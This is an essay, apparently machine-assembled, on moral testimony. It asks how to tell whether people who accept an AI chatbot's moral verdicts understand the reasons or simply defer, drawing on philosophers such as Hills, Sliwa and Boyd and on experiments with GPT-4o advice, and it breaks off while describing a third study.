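# Telling understanding from deference when people accept an AI's moral verdict

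## Two ways of accepting a moral verdict

A moral verdict is a judgment that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. People get many of their verdicts from other people, and philosophers call it moral testimony when one person tells another what is right or wrong. Chatbots now answer moral questions too, and psychologists have begun to study how far people accept their answers. Someone who agrees with an AI may understand why the verdict is true or may simply trust the system, and it can be very hard for an observer to tell which.

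Philosophers often discuss a case from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always liked eating meat but has lately noticed that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she talks to a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes this because she knows that her friend is usually trustworthy and reliable.

Suppose that another woman, Ruth, has the same worry, but her friend explains that eating animals is wrong because it supports farming practices that cause too much suffering. Ruth thinks about what she knows of farms and decides that a pleasant dinner could not justify that suffering. Both women now hold the same view because of a conversation, but Eleanor has little more than her friend's word, whereas Ruth could lose all confidence in her friend and still have the reason that convinced her. In *Moral testimony*,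 Hills (2019) distinguishes "transmission", which leaves the learner with second-hand knowledge, from "propagation", which leaves her with first-hand knowledge. Philosophers dispute whether Eleanor is at fault, but she and Ruth differ in this way on either view.

*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) imagines a phone app in the friend's role. The user types in a moral question and the app returns a verdict, much as a map app returns directions. Unlike Howell's app, today's chatbots also readily supply an argument, often a fluent one. So a person who accepts a chatbot's verdict has usually heard the kind of argument Ruth heard, but it may not have had the same effect on them.

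### Deference, whole and partial

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls moral testimony "pure" when the speaker gives no reasons for it. Eleanor's friend gives pure testimony, while Ruth's friend gives reasons. Whether testimony is pure depends on what the speaker says, not on what the listener does with it.

Howell says a listener defers when she forms and sustains a belief on the strength of somebody's believing it, and he emphasizes "sustaining". Sometimes we ask for advice and, in getting it, see the reason behind it. Howell does not count this as deference, because the adviser's word prompted the belief but does not sustain it. A person can also begin to defer about a view she already holds. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, describes someone who thinks it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and then meets a professional ethicist who agrees. She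 is so impressed by the ethicist's sophistication that she loses track of her old reasons, and from then on she holds the view only because the ethicist holds it. Her opinion has not changed, so a study that measured only how far opinions moved after advice would not detect her deference.

Deferential acceptance is accepting a verdict because the source gave it. Some philosophers deliberately limit themselves to the extreme case. Lewis, for example, discusses only deference in which an outright belief rests completely on another's say-so. Much real advice-taking is less clear-cut. Hills contrasted simply believing what one hears with treating it as a guide to one's own reflection, and Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, objected that many cases lie in between, depending on how much help the person wants. Deference is partial when someone accepts a verdict partly because of the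 source and partly because of the reasons.

A restaurant scene in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* shows one way to accept a moral verdict. Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, because the value of their lives outweighs the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart. Sascha takes her word about the cuttlefish, but he applies moral reasoning he already held. He would drop the verdict if he stopped trusting her about marine biology or stopped caring about intelligent life.

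In other cases, either the trust or the reasons alone would be enough to support accepting the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares this to a table that would stand on either its four corner legs or a fifth leg in the middle. An endorser (a person who accepts an AI's verdict after hearing it) might rely on both trust and reasons in this way, and removing one of them would then make no visible difference.

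Mixed acceptance does seem to occur with AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), many of the participants who had read an AI's reasoning about moral dilemmas said in interviews that the model was intellectually superior, had access to humanity's ethical norms and was free from emotional bias. The study's interpretation is that people incorporated the AI's arguments into their thinking. That may be right, but these remarks are about the adviser, and people who had been given no argument could equally have made them.

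### Grasp and basis

Ruth has what is usually called moral understanding, a grasp of why a verdict is true, and Eleanor lacks it. Hills treats this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in her own words, draw the verdict from the reasons, and do the same for cases that are similar but not identical. Understanding in this sense requires the verdict to be true, though people can still follow an argument for a false one.

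Knowing whether an endorser has this grasp doesn't tell us why she accepted the verdict. Hills herself writes of having moral understanding and of using it to make one's judgments, and a person might have it without using it. The "basis" of an endorser's acceptance here means what her acceptance rests on, which her ability to grasp the reasons doesn't settle. Epistemologists have long drawn this distinction for beliefs in general, between the good reasons a person has and the reasons for which she believes.

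Philosophers have not agreed on what makes something the basis of a belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists several accounts. On one, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. On another, it rests on whatever reason the person would give in its defence. The two accounts give the same answer for most everyday beliefs. But someone who endorses an AI's verdict when she has just read a polished argument for it can repeat that argument, whatever persuaded her. The first account is therefore more useful in such cases.

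We also can't tell from people's stated trust in an adviser whether they accepted its verdict through understanding or deference. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas.

Grasp and basis can vary separately, which gives four combinations. Two more invented characters fill the places that Ruth and Eleanor leave empty.

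| | Acceptance rests on the reasons | Acceptance rests on the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Grasps the reasons** | Ruth | Colin |
| **Does not grasp the reasons** | Dana | Eleanor |

Ruth's is understanding-based acceptance: she grasps the reasons, and she accepts the verdict because of them. Eleanor does neither.

Colin asks a chatbot whether he may read his teenage daughter's messages. It says no, and gives an argument about privacy and her growing need to run her own life. Colin can recite the argument, which takes only a good memory, but he can also put it in his own words, and he sees at once that it also rules out reading a diary she keeps in a drawer. Yet he accepts the verdict because he thinks the chatbot is wiser than he is. He has heard good arguments on both sides of this question, and they have never moved him much. If the chatbot had said yes, he would have read the messages.

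Epistemologists have argued for half a century over a much stranger case with the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it from a 1971 work by Lehrer. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight murders, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in the cards, and the cards indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning which shows, as he recognises, that the cards were right. But he badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found, and only the cards can overcome that wish; the reasoning alone never could.

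Lehrer thought the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge, and concluded that the lawyer's belief must rest on it after all. Goldman replied that if the lawyer really fixes his belief solely by the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows. Whatever one thinks about knowledge, Goldman's approach is the one that helps with endorsers. If someone found a mistake in the complicated reasoning, the lawyer would go on believing exactly as before, and the same is true of Colin.

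Dana's case is harder to classify. A chatbot tells her not to order the cuttlefish because cuttlefish are intelligent, and she orders something else. Her acceptance depends on that reason. If she read in a reliable book that cuttlefish are dim, she would order them, and she does not care whether a chatbot or a waiter raised the point. But she cannot say why intelligence should matter, or whether anything follows about pigs. One may doubt that a belief can rest on a reason the believer does not grasp at all, but Dana presumably feels at least that intelligence counts for something. Hers is probably best seen as the limiting case, in which a person accepts a verdict for a reason she barely understands.

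People can take reasons on trust as well as verdicts, so not everyone who can name a reason without understanding it belongs with Dana. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, discuss a person who accepts, on someone's say-so, that an action is wrong because it is unjust. She can give a reason, but it came from the same source as the verdict, and both rest on her trust in that source. On Fritz's reading of Hills, deferring about why something is wrong does not give a person a grasp of the reasons. Someone who takes both the verdict and the reasons from an AI on trust therefore belongs with Eleanor, even if she can say more than Eleanor can to support the verdict.

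Not everyone who accepts a verdict will fit the table. Besides the mixed cases, a reader might be won over by the prose, without deferring to the source or weighing the reasons. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an experiment that compared ChatGPT-4's answers to moral questions with those of university undergraduates, attributes the perceived superiority to the style of the language.

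### What agreement is evidence of

The difference between these people matters most when somebody uses human agreement to show that an AI judges well, or better than we do. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice on fifty ethical dilemmas from GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model when the study was done, and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's "Ethicist" column. The raters put the model ahead on almost every measure, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In another part of the research, evaluators agreed with the AI's assessments somewhat more often than with other people's. An early version of the paper, quoted in Scientific American, said that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level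 expertise in moral reasoning". The published title uses the more cautious phrase "*perceived* moral expertise".

People's approval of an adviser's advice is some evidence that the adviser has expertise if they worked through the advice and found it sound. It is much weaker evidence if they approved because they thought the adviser was clever or because the advice read well.

Eleanor's agreement is limited evidence about whether eating meat is wrong, because it follows the opinion of whoever she asked. Sliwa points out that many sensible and generally reliable people think eating meat is permissible, and that Eleanor would have believed the same if she had happened to ask one of them. If the friend were an AI, her agreement would show that she trusts the AI, but she cannot have found its argument good because she has not checked it. Whether agreement from many such people would be better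 evidence is a separate question.

The AI's good reputation may be deserved. Howell notes that one can learn that a moral adviser is reliable, for instance by checking its answers to questions one can judge for oneself, and then rely on it for others. But then the track record is the evidence for the AI's judgment, and Eleanor's agreement on the new question adds no further evidence because it results from that record.

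Ruth's agreement is a modest check, because she would not have agreed if she had noticed that the premise about farms was false or that the argument would also forbid things she is sure are fine. She can still be wrong. A bad argument can persuade a careful person, and understanding the reasons someone offers doesn't guarantee that they are the right reasons.

Dana would catch a false claim about cuttlefish but not a bad inference from a true one. Colin's acceptance of the verdict is worth no more than Eleanor's, because it reflects his faith in the chatbot, but he may still be able to assess the argument competently. An experimenter who looks only at how well people explain the verdict will mistake Colin for Ruth.

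To tell such people apart, researchers can ask them to reconstruct the AI's argument in their own words, judge new cases and answer objections. Researchers can also withdraw the source or one of the premises and ask them to judge again.

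## What moral understanding requires, and whether being told can supply it

Ruth understands why eating meat is wrong and Eleanor does not, but testing for that difference requires a fuller account of Ruth's understanding. Hills set out the best-known account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, and much of the later literature builds on it or attacks it. On her view, a person who understands why a verdict is true must accept the verdict, accept the right reason for it, and be able to do six things with them. She writes *p* for the verdict, *q* for the reason why it is true, and *p′* and *q′* for a similar but not identical verdict and reason.

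### The six abilities

Let *p* be the verdict that eating meat is wrong, and *q* the fact that farming causes animals too much suffering. If Ruth understands why *p*, she can do all of the following:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why *p*. When her friend describes the farms, Ruth sees how the suffering counts against the dinner.
2. Explain why *p* in her own words. She can tell her brother why she has stopped buying bacon without borrowing her friend's phrases.
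3. Conclude that *p* from the information that *q*. A film that showed the farms and offered no moral comment would have been enough for her to reach the verdict.
4. Conclude that *p′* from the information that *q′*. She learns that fur farmers keep mink in small wire cages, and judges that it is wrong to buy a mink coat.
5. Give the right explanation, *q*, when she has only the verdict *p*. If someone asked her why eating meat is wrong, she would mention the suffering and not the price of steak.
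6. Give the right explanation, *q′*, when she has only the verdict *p′*. If she heard that buying a mink coat is wrong, she would guess that the reason had to do with how the mink live.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, quotes Hills as saying that each ability is necessary and that the six may be enough together, provided that *p* is true and *q* really is the reason. Croce (2019) points out in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* that moral understanding comes in degrees because the abilities do. Hills also says that a person need only succeed "in the right sort of circumstances". Someone who fails because she is tired or has misread the question may still understand perfectly well.

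An endorser who has just read an AI's argument can supply *p* or *q* from memory. Her memory helps less with the fourth and sixth abilities because they concern cases the AI did not discuss.

### Knowledge without understanding

Hills allows that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, though her view is sometimes simplified into a denial of this. In a second version of Eleanor's story, which Sliwa discusses, a friend named Mary, who has thought a lot about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Hills says, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and even knows why. But Eleanor has no idea what to say about fish, or about animals from better farms, so Hills concludes that she has knowledge without understanding.

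Hills considers several arguments against moral knowledge by testimony and finds them unconvincing. Some moral knowledge is know-how, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising, and is hard to pass on by telling. But people can tell each other that one ought to be kind, which is an ordinary proposition. A listener can also understand the claim that a remark was unkind without knowing what made it unkind. Reliable advisers may be hard to find when people disagree so much about ethics, but Eleanor only needs a friend who is right about eating meat.

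Understanding is harder to pass on because it consists of abilities, which people develop through practice. Nobody learns to swim by hearing the strokes described. Hills thinks moral understanding is similar enough that testimony does not usually transmit it.

Robert Hopkins also criticizes moral deference, but for a different reason. He accepts that testimony can make moral knowledge available, but thinks a further norm forbids us to use it. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes him as saying that "one should not exploit that resource". On his view, we have the right to a moral belief only if we grasp for ourselves the grounds that make it true. So for Hopkins, Eleanor is not entitled to her belief, while for Hills she has knowledge but lacks understanding, which is better. Hills adds that Hopkins treats his requirement as distinctively moral. She thinks it can also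 be rational, simply as a way of inquiring, to aim at understanding and pass up knowledge that a friend could have supplied.

### The case against deferring

One drawback of deferring is practical. Boyd borrows an example from Sliwa's 2012 paper in which a man sees a child drowning, hesitates because he is wearing an expensive new suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. He does, but Boyd observes that he may be no better prepared for the next emergency, when the suit is old or the person drowning is a short adult.

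Another drawback of moral deference is that the resulting action may lack what philosophers call moral worth. An action has moral worth when the person does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and thought that only the first shopkeeper's action had moral worth. Hills imagines a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him that it was right. There may be nothing wrong with his motives, but he is responding to another person's opinion, which is not what makes honest dealing right. Sarah McGrath, another critic of moral deference, makes a similar argument.

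Markovits, who defends some deferential actions against this charge, compares them to following a doctor's advice. If my doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have a good reason to take it, and if I take it for that reason, surely I have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills doubts that Markovits can then distinguish the patient's action, which is based on the doctor's advice, from the doctor's, which is based on evidence about the drug.

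Howell, who imagined the Google Morals app, thinks the problem is with the user's character. On Hills's summary, he accepts that people can learn moral truths from testimony and need not do anything wrong when they act on them. But a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, and a verdict she has simply accepted from someone else may not connect with any of them. She might believe that she ought to give a lot of money to the needy and feel no inclination to do so. Hills is only partly persuaded, because people who "just see" that giving is right can be equally unmoved, and a verdict from a friend may fit well with everything else one thinks. Trusting a reliable friend could even be a first step towards the integration that Howell wants.

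*Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, summarises a more social argument from Fileva. Communities work out their morals together, so a person who never uses her own judgment free-rides on everyone else's. She also does nothing to catch the mistakes of the authorities she follows. That second point seems stronger when the authority is a chatbot that millions of people consult.

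### Replies to the critics

In her 2012 paper, Sliwa argues that philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from strange examples. People ask for moral advice all the time, usually for good reasons. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents to pay more towards the wedding than hers. Because they will have to pay any shortfall themselves, they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. A schoolgirl can't decide whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her, and she has reason to worry that she will make excuses for them. More reflection might make matters worse for these people, because it could be as biased as their first thoughts and would give them a chance to talk themselves out of good advice. Sliwa adds that some people are better at recognising certain wrongs, much as an experienced doctor notices things in an X-ray that a beginner misses.

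Sliwa then looks for other faults in the strange examples. The man by the lake is disturbing because he needed to ask, but given that need, phoning a friend was the best thing he could do. Eleanor, who asks one friend about a controversial question, makes the same mistake as the owner of a disputed Monet who asks one expert and ignores those who disagree. Others ask for moral advice because they want someone to blame if things go wrong. All these faults can occur outside morality, and she concludes that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind.

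Hills seems to have moved towards a milder view. In a 2009 passage that Sliwa quotes, she called it unacceptable for an adult who can think about moral questions to refuse to do so. Her 2013 article says only that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal, and it uses drinking as an analogy. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who couldn't stop at one may do better not to imitate her. Similarly, a person with poor moral judgment may do best to find a good adviser and follow the advice. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising less obvious cases. Jones thinks he should have believed the women he lived with when they told him that certain men were sexist, even though he couldn't see why.

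Deferring, then, can be less than ideal without being wrong, and it need not reduce anyone's understanding. Eleanor had none to lose, and she can still think about farms after her friend has spoken. Deference can do more harm to someone who already has reasons of her own, like the woman in Fritz's example. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, doubts that moral testimony raises a distinctive puzzle, and regards its legitimacy as a moral or political question as much as one about knowledge.

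Someone testing endorsers can leave much of this unresolved. Hills and Sliwa disagree about what is wrong with deference, but they agree that Mary is better placed than Eleanor. An experiment showing that people defer to an AI tells us why they accept its verdicts. It doesn't settle whether they ought to have thought for themselves, and for someone like Peter the answer may be no.

### What other people think of deference

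Many of these arguments start from a feeling that Eleanor has done something odd, and experimenters have tested how widely people share it. In Andow's (2020) *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, participants were less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony than if it came from first-hand experience, but they made no such distinction for descriptive beliefs. There was also some sign that they saw relying on moral testimony as less legitimate because they expected more disagreement and deception about morality.

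Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested a different explanation, that deferring about morality seems like a failure to be true to oneself. She gave each of 451 people in the United States one of two stories about Eleanor, who becomes a vegetarian after a friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. In one story Eleanor takes the friend's word for it, and in the other she thinks the matter through. Participants rated how positively they felt about her on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she thought for herself. The gap was wider when Brick asked whether Eleanor was being true to herself (2.50 against 3.82).

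In a second experiment, with about 900 people and seven-point scales, Brick added two stories in which Eleanor asks a friend how to cook meat. People felt equally positive about her whether she took the cooking advice on trust or looked into it herself, with an average of 4.94 in both cases. For the moral question, the average was 4.11 when she deferred and 4.81 when she looked into it herself. Since 4 was the neutral point, people felt less warmly towards Eleanor when she deferred about morality but did not dislike her.

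The wording may explain part of that contrast. The story about moral deference says that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further", but the story about cooking advice does not. Readers might have marked her down for not thinking, whatever the subject. It is also hard to be sure that doubts about Eleanor's authenticity caused the cooler feelings, as Brick's analysis suggests, because the same people gave both ratings of the same story.

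Brick's participants were judging somebody else, and people who disapprove of deference in a story may still defer themselves. But if people disapprove of deference, someone who endorses an AI's verdict has a motive to present it as her own conclusion. Researchers therefore have some reason not to rely on her account of why she agreed.

### How a speaker can help someone understand

Hills denies that testimony usually transmits understanding, but people can still come to understand something because of what another person says. Landes and colleagues explain how with an example that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He could tell Sonja, and her belief would depend on him, or he could point at the window, and she would see the rain for herself whether or not he was honest. Landes and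 colleagues say that Rahij acts as an authority when he tells her and as a source of inspiration when he points. They take this to be Hills's distinction between transmission and propagation. A good argument can work like pointing if the listener follows it and sees that the conclusion holds.

The speaker does not even have to be serious. In another of their examples, Rahij has a running joke that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that there is a mistake in it. Rahij didn't know about the mistake, so she can't have learned of it by trusting him. Similarly, a chatbot could help someone to a moral insight even if it has no beliefs of its own and no claim to expertise.

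Boyd thinks testimony can be a source of understanding. In his example, a girl knows that hitting her sister during an argument is wrong because it would hurt her sister and causing pain is bad. She has never considered that her brother can suffer. She hits him to get a toy, and her mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. The girl already has the reasons and only has to extend them to her brother. Sascha does something similar when he learns that cuttlefish are intelligent.

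Boyd calls testimony "cooperative" when what the listener already grasps plays a significant part in explaining and justifying her new belief. He says such testimony, that *p* because *q*, can be the source of her understanding why *p*, but only if she already grasps a related verdict and the reasons for it, and regards the speaker as trustworthy. When her own grasp contributes little, he calls the testimony "predominantly deferential". The two differ in degree, because all testimony relies on something the listener already knows. Someone who has never heard of Frida Kahlo can learn that Kahlo died in 1954 but has nothing to connect it with, whereas an admirer who hears that a lost Kahlo painting has turned up can connect the news with what she already knows about the painter.

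A person's existing understanding helps them understand only some new cases. The girl's reasons for not hitting her sister have too little to do with lying to help her understand why she shouldn't lie to her brother.

On Boyd's account, the listener continues to depend on the speaker, unlike in the rain example. Boyd says that if the girl came to distrust her mother's moral advice, she would give up her belief about her brother and lose her understanding too. One may doubt this, since she has seen her brother cry and no longer seems to need her mother's word. His claim is more convincing for Sascha, who can't check from his table whether cuttlefish are clever. If Boyd is right about even some of these cases, an endorser who drops a verdict after learning that the AI is unreliable may, like Sascha, have understood it well.

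Jones and Schroeter agree with Hills that testimony does not transmit understanding, but they think it can give people knowledge of reasons, and that people can then act for those reasons. Someone might know on good authority that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike now. She can strike out of solidarity even if she doesn't see why it outweighs everything else. Her dependence on her source will show when she faces a similar decision later and has to ask again. If she comes to see how the reason supports the conclusion, on their view she has learned from the speaker and no longer relies on testimony.

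Jones and Schroeter also warn against refusing to defer. In their example, a Dean sits on a committee appointing a philosopher. He can't see for himself why the philosophers' favoured candidate is excellent, so he threatens to block the appointment, believing he is being conscientious. If he had trusted his colleagues, he could have supported the candidate for being excellent, even though he would have known this only through them. They think moral decisions that people make together can break down in the same way.

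### Advisers that instruct and advisers that prompt

Landes and colleagues apply the contrast between authority and inspiration to artificial moral advisers, AI systems that would help people become morally better. An "authority machine" issues verdicts for users to follow, such as that they should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An "inspiration machine" helps users make up their own minds, for instance by asking why someone might choose the pizza. The worry about authority machines is that users would stop exercising their moral skills and gradually lose them, much as drivers who follow a navigation app don't learn their way around. If the machine broke down, its users would be no better at moral questions than before they had it, and perhaps worse.

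Landes and colleagues compare three designs for AI advisers that other philosophers have proposed. An exhaustive adviser would make the whole decision. An auxiliary adviser would apply values that the user had chosen beforehand, but the user could still accept its recommendations without seeing how they followed from those values. A Socratic adviser, the design they favour, would question the user instead of telling her what to do. Whether Socratic advisers would leave users with more understanding is an empirical question.

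You can't tell from the wording of an answer alone which kind of machine produced it, because much depends on how the user treats the answer. A user may take "Are you sure you want to order steak?" as an instruction, while a flat assertion that steak is the right choice because it gives the most pleasure may start someone thinking.

Even an inspiration machine needs some credibility, or its users won't bother to think about what it says. Sonja laughs when Rahij asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but takes the question seriously when a colleague trained in statistics asks it. So trust in a source can lead someone to examine an argument properly.

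### Disputes over the abilities

Hills's list is controversial. Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and distinguishes this capacity from particular instances of understanding, much as having colour vision differs from seeing that an apple is red. Someone who has read misleading reports about the death penalty might not understand why it is wrong, even though she has the capacity and would understand if she had the facts. In an experiment, a participant who already has a well-developed capacity might judge new cases correctly without having learned anything from the AI's argument.

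Sliwa argues that understanding why something is wrong in a particular instance is simply knowing enough about why it is wrong. How much is enough depends on the context. Eleanor knows that animal farming is cruel, while Mary also knows how farmers keep and slaughter the animals, and so knows in what way it is cruel and why. On this account, Mary has no separate mental state of "grasping" that Eleanor lacks, and enough testimony could give Eleanor the same understanding.

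Hills argues that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Suppose a school has handed out wildly inaccurate history books, and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why he was evil but doesn't know why, because she got the accurate book by luck. Sliwa replies that the pupil has displayed her capacity for moral understanding, but that someone can use a capacity and reach the truth without succeeding in the relevant way. Someone who mistakes an apple-shaped box for an apple may be right that there is an apple in front of her, if the box happens to contain one, but she doesn't see the apple. Sliwa also points out that it sounds strange to say someone understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why.

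Croce finds Sliwa's account of understanding too easy to satisfy. An ethicist might tell a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing, go through all the other reasons people might give, and explain how it can be theft when nothing material has gone missing. The student could know all of this on the ethicist's word and still not grasp how the reasons support the verdict, much as a patient can learn from a doctor why acid reflux worsens asthma without following the explanation. Croce thinks understanding requires grasping this connection, but he argues that testimony can convey it. He concludes that neither Hills nor Sliwa can use facts about testimony to support her position.

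Sliwa's objection to the abilities themselves matters more for designing tests. All six concern moral reasoning, which she thinks is too narrow. People can also gain moral understanding through perception and first-hand experience, and may have it even when they can't put it into words. Her 2012 paper describes how experience can sharpen judgment: someone who grew up with many siblings may be more sensitive to unfairness, and a student from a minority group may recognise a racist remark that her white classmates miss. Such people might show their understanding by judging cases well rather than by explaining their judgments.

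Croce connects this with an older dispute about virtue. Intellectualists hold that a virtuous person must be able to explain why she acts as she does, and anti-intellectualists deny it. The dispute doesn't depend on whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, since someone could think that it is and still insist on the ability to reason. Croce argues that Linda Zagzebski's well-known theory, which explains morality by reference to exemplary people, can't be neutral in this dispute and fits better with anti-intellectualism.

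Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, thinks understanding why acts are right or wrong is only part of moral understanding. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price enormously. The manager can explain why this would be wrong, and can judge a range of similar cases correctly. But he sees no reason to care whether he can justify himself to the patients, and concludes that he should go ahead. Dishaw thinks the manager lacks understanding as well as good character, because a merely weak-willed manager would conclude that he shouldn't raise the price, and then do it anyway. This manager doesn't understand how the wrongness of an act bears on what to do, and a test of only verdicts and explanations would miss that.

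Dishaw's other main example, adapted from Sliwa, is a journalist who must decide what to tell her family about a dangerous assignment. She weighs the sleepless nights the truth would give them against the wrong of lying to them, and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that the journalist ought to have told the truth. Nobody can understand why a false verdict is true, so she lacks the kind of understanding Hills describes. Yet she has grasped much of what matters in her situation. Similarly, a participant who thinks carefully and rejects an AI's correct verdict may understand more than one who accepts it on trust.

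The table matches each test to the abilities it draws on, numbered as in Hills's list. The last column shows who would reject the test, meaning they would deny that a person who fails it must lack understanding.

| Test | What it probes | Who would reject it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the AI's argument | Abilities 1, 2 and 5 | Sliwa and the anti-intellectualists, because a person may understand without being able to explain |
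| Judging new cases | Ability 4, and ability 6 if people must also give reasons | Sliwa and the anti-intellectualists, but only where people must give reasons. Dishaw would allow that a wrong verdict can go with partial understanding |
| Answering objections | No single ability on the list, though it draws on 2 and 4 | Sliwa and the anti-intellectualists, if people have to put their answers into words |
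| Judging again without the source | None of the six; it probes the basis of the acceptance | Boyd, because understanding can depend on a speaker's word |
| Judging again without a premise | Mainly the basis, with some help from ability 3 | None of these accounts rules it out, but a person may have other good reasons for the verdict |

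## Comparing advice with reasons and advice without them

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people for their verdicts on two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In the switch dilemma, someone can save five people by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. After giving a verdict, each participant read an argument from ChatGPT for the opposite one. About 32 per cent then reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma, and 37 per cent did so in the footbridge dilemma.

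About a third of these people reversed their verdict after reading ChatGPT's argument, but the argument may not have convinced them all. Everyone read an argument, so we don't know how many would have reversed if ChatGPT had simply disagreed with them. People were more likely to reverse if they had been unsure of their first verdict or had found the question hard. Persuasion and deference could each explain this, because an unsure person has more reason both to listen to an argument and to take someone's word.

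The simplest way to tell understanding from deference is to add a group that hears the AI's verdict but not its argument. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects. If the argument is what persuades people, those who read it should then shift further toward the verdict than those who hear only the verdict. If both groups shift equally far, the argument seems to have added nothing, and deference starts to look like the better explanation.

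People's own accounts of what influenced them are a poor guide, though asking for them would be easier. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an earlier experiment in which people read a statement for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Eighty per cent said the statement had not influenced them, but when they estimated how they would have answered without it, their estimates leaned towards the side they had read.

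### Changing the adviser and keeping the advice

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments with people in the UK, and only the last compared advice with and without reasons. In the first two, they kept the advice the same and changed what people believed about the adviser. Someone who defers to an adviser because she thinks highly of it should be harder to persuade when she thinks less of it.

In Study 1, 189 people considered six everyday conflicts between their own interests and someone else's, such as whether to skip a birthday party to see a favourite band. Each conflict came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, though some participants read that the advice came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Some people received only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish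 option to the altruistic one.

People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points nearer the selfish end of the scale than people who read altruistic advice. The adviser's name made no reliable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as somewhat more reliable than ChatGPT. Wolff, in a dissertation reporting four studies, also found no meaningful difference in how much AI and human advisers persuaded people.

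This is surprising, because people are wary of AI moral advisers when researchers ask about them directly. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people and found that participants were more averse to moral advice from an AI than from a human. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human. People can evidently have a low opinion of AI advisers and still move towards what one recommends.

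In Study 2, Landes and colleagues had 490 people try a good or a bad adviser. Participants first answered a dilemma and then used "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o following hidden instructions. It gave useful answers in half of the conditions, and in the other half its answers were beside the point and sometimes ridiculous. When one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the good adviser's quality at 38 and the bad adviser's at −33.

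AdviceAI then gave advice on the dilemma that participants had answered at the start. Landes and colleagues had taken this advice from Study 1, so it was sensible in both cases. Participants moved towards it whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been sensible or nonsensical, and if anything they moved slightly further when it had been nonsensical. Given the published margin of error, a good record is unlikely to have added more than about 5 points to an effect of around 24.

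That is fairly strong evidence against one kind of deference, in which people follow an adviser because of its record. But a sensible answer can also improve an adviser's reputation. By the end of the study the bad adviser's rating had risen from −33 to about zero, so some participants may have decided that they could trust AdviceAI on this question. Landes and colleagues recognise this possibility. A reader might take four competent sentences as a sign that the adviser knows what it is talking about, without weighing the reasons they contain.

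### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Study 3 tested whether the reasons themselves persuaded people. All 663 participants received advice from the good version of AdviceAI, and it always recommended the selfish option. One dilemma was whether to sell a laptop to a stranger after promising it to an uncle for less money.

A third of the participants read the advice from the earlier studies, which said that the extra money could pay for education or new technology and that the uncle would probably understand. Another third read only a recommendation to take the higher offer. A neutral restatement of the situation followed it, to make the message about as long as the original advice. The rest read that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the sale.

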